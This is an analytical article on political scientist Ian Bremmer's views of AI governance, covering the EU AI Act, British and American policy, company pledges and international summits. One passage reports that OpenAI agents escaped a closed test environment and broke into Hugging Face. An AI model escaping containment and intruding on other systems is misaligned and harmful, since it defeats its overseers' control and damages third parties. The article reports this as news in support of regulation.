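# Ian Bremmer's assessments of national and international AI regulation

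## Who Bremmer is and the standards he applies to AI rules

Ian Bremmer is an American political scientist. He founded Eurasia Group, a consultancy that advises businesses on political risk, and GZERO Media, which covers international affairs for a general audience. Since 2023 he has also regularly commented in public on how governments handle artificial intelligence (AI), assessing the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the declarations that leaders sign at summits. He also served on the advisory body on AI that the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, who served for a year in their personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Bremmer, and an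 editorial disclosure in GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* adds that he was one of the body's rapporteurs.

His standards for judging such efforts come mostly from one essay, *The AI Power Paradox* by Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), which *Foreign Affairs* published that August. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was by then chief executive of another AI company, Inflection AI. In an interview on the day of publication, PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), Bremmer said he had felt unable to write the essay alone because he is a political scientist, not a technologist. The standards are therefore joint work, and Bremmer puts them differently in a few places when he speaks for himself.

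### The paradox and the technopolar order

The AI power paradox is Bremmer and Suleyman's claim that AI creates policy problems and that its rapid change makes them increasingly hard to solve. A government that waits to regulate faces stronger frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and many more people who can run the previous generation, because older capabilities become cheap. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with models less than a sixtieth of its size. Rivalry makes waiting likely, because the United States and China each fear the other's lead more than the technology and neither wants to slow down.

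In Bremmer's view, even a government willing to regulate AI would find that it is not in control. Before the essay, in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, Bremmer (2021) had already called the world "technopolar", meaning that big technology companies have become geopolitical actors in their own right and hold, in their own domains, power that once belonged only to states. GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, Bremmer's own summary of the essay, describes companies as exerting sovereignty over the rules of their "digital fiefdoms". He and Suleyman make an exception for China, where the state has absorbed its technology firms. When PBS asked him what the essay's title meant, Bremmer talked about this shift of power to companies and not about the speed of change, which suggests that he sees the shift as the central issue.

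At a meeting that autumn, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy complained that Bremmer and Suleyman had overlooked nearly a decade of work on AI governance at the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Bremmer replied that he knew of the work, but that national leaders had never before treated AI as a priority. His reply is fair about political attention, but it is a weaker defence of the essay's call to build a regulatory framework from scratch. Suleyman himself told the same audience that existing regulatory regimes could achieve a lot.

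Bremmer and Suleyman want to build what they call "technoprudentialism", which means finding and reducing AI's risks to global stability without choking off innovation. The word adapts "macroprudential", the term for financial oversight that covers dangers that could spread through the whole system as well as the health of each bank. Bremmer likes the comparison because rival powers cooperate on finance. In a video commentary that shares the essay's title, *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer (2023) pointed out that Americans, Chinese and Europeans keep working together in the financial institutions despite their other quarrels, because a breakdown of global finance would hurt them all.

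### The five principles

Bremmer and Suleyman's first standard is precaution. Because some harms from AI could be vast and irreversible, they want rules that prevent harm before it happens. They put the burden of proof on the developer and owner, who must show that a system is safe above "some reasonable threshold", which they do not specify. A law that let companies release whatever they liked and gave victims a right to sue afterwards would not meet this standard, however large the damages. Suleyman was more tentative when speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he floated a higher burden of proof for developers as an idea he held lightly.

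In his video, Bremmer also applied the precautionary principle to regulators, because clumsy rules can be dangerous and can cut off innovation. On that reading, the principle can count against a law as easily as for one, and the essay gives no method for deciding which. In 2023 he suspected that some of the talk about machines escaping human control was performative. But *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), a GZERO Media staff summary, quoted him as "increasingly convinced" that the people urging Washington to slow AI development are right, though he doubted a slowdown would happen.

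A rule is agile if someone can revise it quickly when the technology changes. Bremmer contrasts this with the UN Security Council, NATO and the European Union, whose founders made them hard to change so that they would be hard to break. An AI statute could have the same problem if, for example, it applied only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and only the legislature could change that threshold. Bremmer and Suleyman say the computation used in the largest training runs grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at a hundred times the largest run at the time would cover no models at first and every leading model about two years later, so the statute would fail unless a regulator could change the threshold.

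An inclusive agreement must involve everyone whose cooperation it needs in practice. Technology companies matter most, because governments "neither understand nor control AI", but scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society groups must also take part. A treaty that diplomats drafted alone and then presented to the companies would fail. On PBS, Bremmer called governments trying to run the new institutions alone "a road to ruin".

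The fourth principle, impermeability, is the most demanding. Bremmer and Suleyman think that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country, company or technology, because one dangerous model that escapes control can do damage anywhere. Climate change is different, since every country's effort adds to the total. AI rules must therefore reach every country and the whole supply chain, from chip factories to end users. Joining should be easy and leaving difficult, so an agreement that any member could quit at a month's notice without penalty would fail the test. Taken literally, every national law would fail too, because it stops at the border. The principle makes more sense as a test of the whole system of rules than of any single law.

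Rules must also be targeted, with the tool matched to the risk. Depending on the risk, regulators might step in where companies collect data or where advanced chips are sold. Voluntary guidance is enough for some uses, but others need strict enforcement. A single licence for all AI, with the same conditions for a spam filter as for a model that could help design a pathogen, would fail. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made much the same point at the Council on Foreign Relations. She said that the aviation regulator should handle AI in aeroplanes and that a single bill or agency for every AI problem is "never going to work", and Suleyman strongly agreed.

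### The three institutions

Based on these principles, Bremmer and Suleyman would create at least three bodies. One is a scientific panel modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments regular assessments of climate science. Bremmer wants to copy it because, he told the Council on Foreign Relations, 193 countries now accept the same figure for global warming, 1.2 degrees, despite all the disinformation on the subject. People who agree on the nature of a problem have a better chance of regulating it.

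It is less clear how much power the panel should have. Suleyman told PBS that it would have access to all the largest laboratories and would probe and audit their models, which is much more intrusive than summarising science. Two months later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) described a more modest panel. Bremmer and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, were among the seven signatories. This panel would begin purely as a fact-finding body, with no regulatory or policymaking authority, and would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing details. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, according to the sustainable-development institute IISD, in *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel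 on AI*.

Another body would keep the rivalry between the United States and China from becoming an uncontrolled race. Bremmer and Suleyman borrow from arms control: a third party would propose and police limits, and inspectors would monitor advanced chips and data centres. Elsewhere in the essay, they reject nuclear arms control as a model for AI because software is easy to copy and private companies control it. Hardware is easier to monitor, since few factories can make the best chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. But they also concede that a model needs far fewer chips once it has been trained. Inspections could therefore slow the making of new frontier models but would do little about copies of existing ones. Bremmer called this body the hardest piece to put together, and told PBS that it would probably take "a few slaps in the face" in the form of AI crises before the two governments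 cooperated.

The Geotechnology Stability Board would handle those crises. It would be modeled on the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators look for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate their response. Bremmer and Suleyman want the AI version to pool expertise and to deal directly with the largest technology companies, much as financial authorities deal with banks that are too important to fail. It would also police open-source AI. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board would need clear authority to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so.

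### Agility against legal force

That last power exposes a tension in the design. Bremmer and Suleyman insist on binding rules and reject voluntary company pledges as a substitute, yet they also write that nobody can fully specify AI governance at any point in time. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), their article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, goes further, arguing that rules governments pass today may be irrelevant within months, so it would be a mistake to box regulators in. Binding rules are valuable largely because people cannot easily change or abandon them, but this also makes them slow to update.

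The FSB has a way round the problem, but it does not meet the essay's requirements. By its own account, the FSB rests on no treaty and its policies have no legal force. Its members agree minimum standards and commit to implementing them at home, which works because they are the authorities with the power to do so. The global standards stay flexible, and the legal force comes from national law. AI rules could be divided in the same way. For example, a statute could set the duty to test a model, and a regulator could update the tests. But this arrangement depends on every important country having a capable AI regulator and choosing to follow the common standard. A country that declines leaves the kind of gap that the principle of impermeability is meant to rule out. A board modelled on the FSB also could not order anyone to take down a model. Governments would have to grant it that power by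 treaty or national law, and the essay does not explain how they would do this while keeping the board able to act quickly.

### A seat for companies, and the danger of capture

The inclusive principle carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledge this risk and respond that companies should not have the same rights as states, that some decisions belong to governments alone, and that states should always keep a final veto over policy.

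The essay and Bremmer's own remarks differ on how large a role companies should have. The essay would make companies signatories to any agreement on AI. On the day it came out, Bremmer told PBS that he did not know whether companies should sign treaties, and the next day he said that they should not have equal votes. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he was "not super comfortable" with hybrid government by states and companies. He might have preferred something else with ten years to spare and a more stable American government, but he thought the matter too urgent. The Geotechnology Stability Board departs on this point from its model, the FSB, which lists only public authorities and international bodies as members and gives banks no seat.

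The veto is a weak safeguard because a government will only block a proposal that it recognises as bad. Capture usually happens earlier, through whoever supplies the facts and the first draft, and according to the essay, governments do not understand the technology. Regulators with the talent and access to inspect leading models themselves would be a better protection, which Bremmer and Suleyman mention under the heading of targeting. A veto also presumes that the state is independent of the companies. Bremmer doubted this by May 2025, when he wrote in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that some American technology leaders had gone from wanting to escape the state to trying to capture it. If they succeed, they will control the veto too. Companies already have a seat in international talks. Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China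 divide*, found that corporate leaders took part in that year's talks.

Suleyman and Bremmer both had a stake in this question. Suleyman was running Inflection AI when he co-wrote an essay that asks governments to let AI companies help write the rules. The essay discloses his position and notes that his company had signed the voluntary pledges it discusses. Bremmer's ties are to Microsoft, GZERO's partner in the Global Stage series of public discussions, which Microsoft also sponsors. In November 2025, Eurasia Group, Microsoft and the technology company G42 presented an AI summit in Abu Dhabi, where Bremmer shared a panel with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to GZERO Media's announcement, *Global Stage at the Abu Dhabi Global AI Summit* (2025). The partnership with Microsoft was still running in July 2026, when Smith spoke at GZERO Media's *Global Stage AI for Good Summit*. These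 ties are most relevant to the claim that no AI regime can work unless it includes the companies. They give less reason to distrust the demand that developers prove their systems safe, because meeting it would take those companies time and money.

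## What he says of European, British and American rules

Bremmer and Suleyman spent one paragraph of their 2023 essay on the rules that governments were then writing. They called these efforts "still inadequate" and gave the European Union, the United Kingdom and the American companies' pledges a sentence or so each. They mainly criticized the efforts' speed and legal force. Bremmer has said more on his own in panel discussions, mostly about the United States. There he repeatedly raises another problem, that nobody has to find out how an AI product affects children or society before its maker releases it.

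### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets heavy duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. A company that sells a high-risk system must document it, manage its risks and make sure a person can oversee it. Separate duties cover the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

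Bremmer and Suleyman called the EU's AI Act the most ambitious attempt to govern AI in any jurisdiction, but dismissed it as too slow because it would not fully apply until 2026, when models would have "advanced beyond recognition". They were judging a draft, since the European Parliament had passed its version in June 2023 but negotiators did not agree on the final text until December.

The timetable has turned out worse than they predicted. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date, more than seven years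 after the proposal, is for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

Meanwhile, AI models changed about as much as Bremmer and Suleyman expected. In the summer of 2023 the best-known AI product was a chatbot that answered questions. By August 2026 Bremmer was discussing an incident in which OpenAI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. GZERO Media reported that he used the incident to argue that the near-total absence of AI governance was becoming untenable.

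Still, better models do not make the whole Act obsolete, because the high-risk duties depend on what a system is used for. Checking hiring software for bias makes as much sense with a 2028 model as with a 2021 one. The Commission sought the delay largely because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready, an ordinary bureaucratic failure that would have happened with slower technology too.

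The Act's rules for AI models are the most likely to become outdated, and the drafters planned for that. The 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added them during negotiations, and the duties have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, and it can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it considers that model just as capable. These powers matter because, as Bremmer and Suleyman pointed out, small models soon match the large ones of a few years earlier.

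A code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts finished it in July 2025 after consulting about a thousand participants, including AI companies. A company can sign the code to help show that it complies with the Act, or show compliance another way, as Meta chose to do. The Act sets the duty, and the code, which is easier to revise, explains how to meet it. This roughly fits Bremmer and Suleyman's principle of agility. The Digital Omnibus also added a ban on apps that produce fake nude images of people, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. European legislators can therefore update the Act within two years when they want to, but they can postpone or weaken it just as easily.

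Bremmer and Suleyman's other criticism was that the Act does not attempt to govern AI globally. That is true, but it applies more widely than they implied, because it covers any company that offers a system in the EU, wherever the company is based. It does not cover models that their makers keep out of Europe, and it exempts military systems. They also gave the Act no credit for requiring sellers of high-risk systems to show that they meet its requirements before they sell. This comes close to the burden of proof that the essay would put on developers.

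Suleyman was much warmer in person. Speaking with Bremmer at the Council on Foreign Relations in late September 2023, he said he was "a big fan" of the EU's approach and praised its definitions and its way of assessing risk. Bremmer was more guarded. He said the Europeans were "way, way ahead" on legislation, partly because they lacked large technology companies. In his account, they saw a market full of American firms making a lot of money and wanted to regulate it without involving those firms, while Washington began by asking the companies what it should do. He declined to say which approach would work better. His description of Europe doesn't fit the code of practice well, because the companies took part in the consultations on it.

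### The British approach

The British government proposed no AI law in its white paper of March 2023. It set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, at first without a legal duty to do so. In a single sentence, Bremmer and Suleyman called this an "even looser, voluntary approach" that "lacks the teeth to be effective". Bremmer does not appear to have judged it on his own.

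The sentence is unfair to the regulators, who do have enforcement powers. Britain's data protection authority, for instance, can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for misusing personal data, whether or not AI was involved. Only the new principles were voluntary. Toner also favoured this arrangement, in which the financial regulator oversees AI in banks and the medical regulator oversees AI in hospitals.

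The approach is much weaker on frontier models, because no existing regulator is responsible for them. The government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test leading models, but gave it no legal power to demand access. The Labour government elected in July 2024 in effect conceded this weakness when it said it would seek to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it introduced no such bill in its first year. Bremmer and Suleyman's criticism was right about the systems that worried them most.

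### The company pledges of July 2023

In July 2023 seven leading AI developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Suleyman's Inflection AI, made voluntary pledges to the White House. They promised to have experts try to make each major new model misbehave before its release (red teaming), to publish the risks they found, and to help people recognise AI-generated material. Bremmer and Suleyman welcomed the pledges but called them no substitute for binding national and international rules.

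Suleyman gave a good reason for that caution at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said the pledges were an important first step, but in some respects they described what his company was already doing, and the companies reported on themselves. Such promises are easy to make, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had changed anything.

Speaking for himself at Davos in January 2024, Bremmer sounded more positive. According to GZERO Media's *On AI regulation, governments must step up to protect our social fabric*, he called the companies' continuing talks with regulators a "win". (The article mentions only talks in May 2023; the pledges came in July.) He said it is important to prevent AI from helping to make a weapon, but he also wanted to "test these things on societies and on children" before their release, which he thought was missing. He added that such tests would have helped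 with social media.

He had been making this argument for months. At the Council on Foreign Relations he objected to "real-time experimentation on the brains of young people" and said it worried him more than any other implication of AI. He thought Americans could learn from China, which limits what children may do online. On 15 November 2023 he moderated a panel at the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Summit in San Francisco, where he compared AI with genetically modified food and with vaccines, which have to pass tests even during a pandemic. He said social media companies had instead released their algorithms and experimented on whole populations. He also distinguished testing how bad actors could abuse a model from testing how it affects people who use it as intended. People tend to confuse the two, and red teaming reveals little about the second.

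The comparison with vaccines has a weakness. A chatbot may change friendships in a school, or trust in a country's news, only once most people there use it, so a small trial comparing users with non-users would miss these effects. Trials of children's development also take years, while Bremmer expects new models to be outdated within months. David Robinson, then head of policy planning at OpenAI, told the San Francisco panel that his company did not think it could work out the effects in advance and preferred to release products gradually and learn. That approach suits a company with products to sell, but the effects are hard to predict.

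One way around this would be to test types of product instead of individual models. A study of how teenagers respond to companion chatbots could stay useful through several generations of the software, and a company could release such a product in a few places first. Bremmer did not go into this detail in any of these appearances, which leaves his most distinctive demand less developed than his others.

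Another panellist, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that companies and governments had written the pledges together without civil society groups. She said such commitments need deadlines and a way for companies to report their progress. Governments could fix these problems without waiting for a legislature to act.

### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that turned part of the pledges into a legal duty. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to require companies developing the most advanced models to notify the government and share their safety test results. The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold and more than any model was then known to have used. The Commerce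 Department could update the figure. Most of the rest of the order, as GZERO Media (2023) described it, asked government departments for studies, reports and recommendations, including standards for watermarking AI-generated material.

In Top Risks 2024, Eurasia Group's annual forecast, Bremmer and Kupchan called Biden's order "groundbreaking" but argued that AI was moving much faster than the order and the other 2023 initiatives they listed. Two weeks after Biden signed it, Bremmer told the San Francisco panel that it was arguably among the most significant developments in Western AI governance, along with the AI Act and the UN's advisory body. His colleague Dev Saxena, who directed Eurasia Group's work on technology and geopolitics, was more effusive in GZERO's coverage. He called the order "extremely comprehensive" and thought its principles could spread to other countries. The Carnegie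 Endowment (2023) likewise read it as a signal to the EU, which was then finishing the AI Act.

Bremmer specifically criticized the order on disinformation. He expected AI to make disinformation worse in the 2024 American election and told the panel that the order would not deal with it in the near term. He was right about the timing, since departments still had to develop the watermarking standards and the order could not make anyone use them. Top Risks 2024 also said there were "no requirements for assessing the impact of AI tools on populations" before their release, the same gap he raised at Davos.

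An executive order can tell government departments how to use powers that Congress has already given them, but it cannot create new ones. One contributor to the Atlantic Council's *What does Biden's new executive order mean for the future of AI?* warned that existing authorities and budgets would limit the order, and that much of its force would depend on slow rule-making afterwards. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributed Biden's reliance on executive power to Congress's failure to agree on legislation, and noted that understaffed agencies would have to do the work. A month before the order, Bremmer told the Council on Foreign Relations that the Senate would not produce legislation before the election, and Congress passed no general AI law in that time.

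Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told GZERO that the order failed to ban harmful uses of AI in federal law enforcement. Brent Skorup of the libertarian Mercatus Center thought it would bring unexpected government scrutiny to modest-sized and open-source companies. Skorup's worry was premature because no known model had yet reached the order's threshold, but it would have become more serious as training runs grew.

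President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required the companies to report regularly, but had not completed it by then.

The revocation complicates the contrast that Bremmer and Suleyman drew between voluntary pledges and binding rules. Biden's reporting duty was binding, but it lasted only as long as the president wanted it. In Top Risks 2024, Bremmer and Kupchan warned that governments and companies would defect from non-binding agreements once the benefits of AI became obvious. They did not mention that a new president could quickly cancel a binding one. The AI Act is much harder to repeal, because both the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree. In 2026 they postponed its duties for high-risk systems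 but kept the law.

This does not make the order a mistake, because with Congress deadlocked, the realistic alternative in 2023 was no federal reporting duty. Biden also acted within months, while the Act took more than three years. Speed and legal force both count in a rule's favor under Bremmer's standards, but those standards don't establish whether a government should prefer a quick rule that its successor can revoke or a durable one that arrives late.

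### The White House accord of September 2026

American policy has since returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the heads or senior leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and have an independent external auditor assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open turning the steps into law later. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

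Unlike the 2023 pledges, the accord has deadlines. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum that the auditors should check for.

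Bremmer does not appear to have published an assessment of the accord. The day before the signing, he released a video, GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), about the growing backlash against AI and possible confrontation between the United States and China. The following week, in GZERO Media's *AI, capitalism, and who pays the price* (2026), he discussed a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the public must accept some harm from AI because the benefits are greater. In November he interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, for GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026), in which Buchanan, not Bremmer, argued for urgent, stronger regulation. Bremmer came closest to the subject in August, a month before the accord, when GZERO's summary of his argument listed companies "unwilling to self-regulate" among the reasons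 for concern.

The accord is welcome but no substitute for binding law, judged by the essay's test for the 2023 pledges. It improves on those pledges because an outside auditor is harder to satisfy than a company reporting on itself. But the auditor examines a company's controls, whereas Bremmer and Suleyman wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe and regulators to have direct access to the most important models.

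Two early critics reached similar conclusions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Without either, a company that dismissed a troublesome auditor would break its word to the president but face no legal penalty under the accord.

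## What he says of the G7 process, the AI summits and the UN

International agreements on AI vary greatly in how much they require of governments. Sometimes governments only agree on facts, for example by accepting a scientific panel's finding that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and nobody has to act on the finding. Sometimes they declare an intent, such as a promise to test models before release, which they can break with no consequence beyond embarrassment. Only an obligation, which a government usually accepts by ratifying a treaty, sets out what it must do and gives others legal grounds to complain if it does not. Regular public reports make a voluntary promise harder to ignore but do not make it binding.

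Nearly everything that the G7, the AI summits and the UN have agreed since 2023 concerns facts or intentions. The Council of Europe went further with a treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024 and will bind the countries that ratify it. In Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2025* (2025), Bremmer and Kupchan listed the Council of Europe, the EU and the UN as sources of "notable" initiatives that year, but thought these would fall behind the technology without strong, lasting support from governments and companies. They did not distinguish the treaty, which can create obligations, from the UN's non-binding recommendations. That is odd given how much weight Bremmer puts on binding rules.

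### The Hiroshima process

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched the Hiroshima AI process in May 2023. By the end of October they had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code asks developers to look for risks before and after release, publish what their models can and cannot do, protect them from theft and help people recognise AI-generated material. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added a scheme under which it publishes developers' answers to a questionnaire about how they apply the code. Outsiders can now compare companies, but only using what the companies report about themselves.

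Bremmer and Suleyman mentioned the G7 process in one sentence of their August 2023 essay, as a sign that policymakers had "begun to wake up". The essay predates the G7's principles and code, and Bremmer does not appear to have judged either since. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, gave her own view in GZERO Media's *AI in 2024*, where she contrasted the binding EU AI Act with the G7's voluntary code.

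One reader wrote to *Foreign Affairs* to object that the essay ignored years of earlier international policy work on AI. Rotenberg made the same complaint at the Council on Foreign Relations. Bremmer and Suleyman do not appear to have published a reply, though they restated their five principles in F&D that December. The closest thing to a response is Bremmer's spoken answer to Rotenberg.

The Hiroshima process supports the letter's argument. OECD countries adopted principles for AI in 2019, the G20 endorsed a version of them weeks later, and the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The G7 built on the OECD's principles, which is probably part of why it could finish a code in five months. Starting from scratch, as Bremmer and Suleyman advised, would have taken longer. But none of the earlier texts was binding, so they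 could fairly have answered that years of work had produced only a shared vocabulary.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Two days after Biden signed his executive order, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that they would work together to understand the risks. *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, an article from Bremmer's company GZERO Media, reported that experts admired Britain for getting China to sign but described the text as a statement of intent with no enforcement power.

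Bremmer's own view appears mainly in Top Risks 2024, which Eurasia Group published two months later. He and Kupchan listed the declaration among the year's "ambitious" initiatives and noted that the United States, China and most of the G20 had signed it. They praised the cooperation "on unusual fronts" but did not discuss what the declaration required. They predicted that governments would settle for the lowest common denominator, whatever politicians could agree on and technology companies did not see as constraining their business. They expected most leaders to turn to wars and the economy once AI was no longer "the current thing", and thought only a major crisis would return their attention to it.

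He was just as cautious in public that winter. GZERO Media's *Digital Governance* reported that he told a discussion at the Paris Peace Forum, about a week after Bletchley, that Americans historically respond to problems like disinformation with lawyers, not censorship. A lawsuit at least imposes a consequence, which the declaration does not, but it comes after the harm. Days later he told the panel in San Francisco that AI was "not going to have global governance tomorrow" and that the technology would move faster than the institutions, according to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit 2023* (2023).

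On that panel he also said he had "very little interest" in discussing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task. He wanted to talk about AI's effects now and over the next year. He seems to have valued the Bletchley summit more for who attended than for its agenda, which focused on the extreme risks of future models and largely left out the harms to children and society that he most wanted governments to test for.

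Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended, defended the summit more fully in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He admitted that the declaration was thin on detail and said that "conference" would have been a better word than "summit", since nobody had come to negotiate binding text. But he thought the only alternative was no meeting. He thought Britain was right to invite China, because no global rules would be credible without Beijing's signature and leaving China out would not slow its AI. He also expected the promise of further meetings to help, since officials and companies get more done when they have a deadline. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* likewise called the summit a substantive contribution to global governance.

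Martin was right about deadlines, at least for a while. The Bletchley summit set up a panel of scientists to write an International AI Safety Report, and the panel had an interim version ready for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This promise was much more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and the signatories included a Chinese company, Zhipu AI. But each company chose its own limit and could change it later.

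Bremmer does not appear to have commented on the Seoul summit. In Top Risks 2025, he and Kupchan mention the British and French summits but not the one in Seoul, which took place between them.

### Paris and Delhi

France hosted the next full summit, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. Bremmer discussed the new name at Davos in January. According to GZERO Media's short summary of his remarks, *Can the US still lead AI innovation while cutting global ties?* (2025), he saw it as a telling sign of the race for AI's economic benefits and said everyone involved with AI was making an "enormous effort" to be competitive and productive. The summary wrongly credits Britain with the renaming. Earlier in January, he and Kupchan had correctly described a "UK-launched" summit that Paris would host under a new name, so the mistake may be GZERO's.

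Events at the Paris summit supported his reading of the name. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that participants had to arrange their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The organisers gave the new International AI Safety Report a back room. The large announcements were about money. President Macron promised €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a €200 billion fund for Europe.

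The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). More than 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The British government complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Observers widely attributed the American refusal partly to language about diversity and inclusion, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote. Washington was also moving away from international rules altogether.

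At Davos Bremmer had also pointed to what he saw as a contradiction in American policy. He said the country doing most to drive AI innovation was "withdrawing from global responsibilities and architecture that it created", such as the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and that he had never seen a leading power do both at once. According to GZERO's summary, he worried that this would make it harder to share AI's benefits fairly, especially with developing countries.

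Vance's supporters would see no contradiction. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech for rejecting precautionary regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation". A government that believes rules hold innovation back has good reason to avoid both domestic rules and international bodies that might impose their own. Bremmer's charge depends on his belief, which long predates his writing on AI, that the most powerful country should also supply the institutions others rely on. He calls a world without such leadership "G-Zero". In Top Risks 2025 he and Kupchan expected the new administration to step back from joint AI work in the G7 for the same reason, although they thought government safety institutes would probably keep cooperating on technical questions.

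Washington did sign the declaration that closed the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists 89 signatories, including China, which sent only a limited delegation. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global structures. American officials spent much of their effort promoting American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partner countries to build their own AI capabilities. That is one answer to Bremmer's worry about developing countries, but it makes them customers without giving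 them a say over the rules.

The number of signatories grew from 28 at Bletchley to more than 60 in Paris and 89 in Delhi, while the subject moved from catastrophic risk to adoption and development. The hosts invited different countries, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they fit Bremmer and Kupchan's prediction about the lowest common denominator. Eighty-nine governments can agree more easily that AI should be useful than that a company should delay a dangerous model.

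Bremmer does not appear to have assessed the Delhi summit. Six weeks before it ended, he and Kupchan wrote that AI was advancing with "next to no governance, alignment, or coordination", a line quoted in Axios' *Ian Bremmer* (2026). In an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV, *AI increasing productivity in sectors but poses risks*, he repeated his older complaint that companies were putting AI into "the fabric of society" without testing it first. Three earlier summits had produced a scientific report and a set of company promises, so "next to no" is harsh but defensible as a description of obligations, though less fair to the work on shared facts, which he had wanted governments to do first.

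### The United Nations

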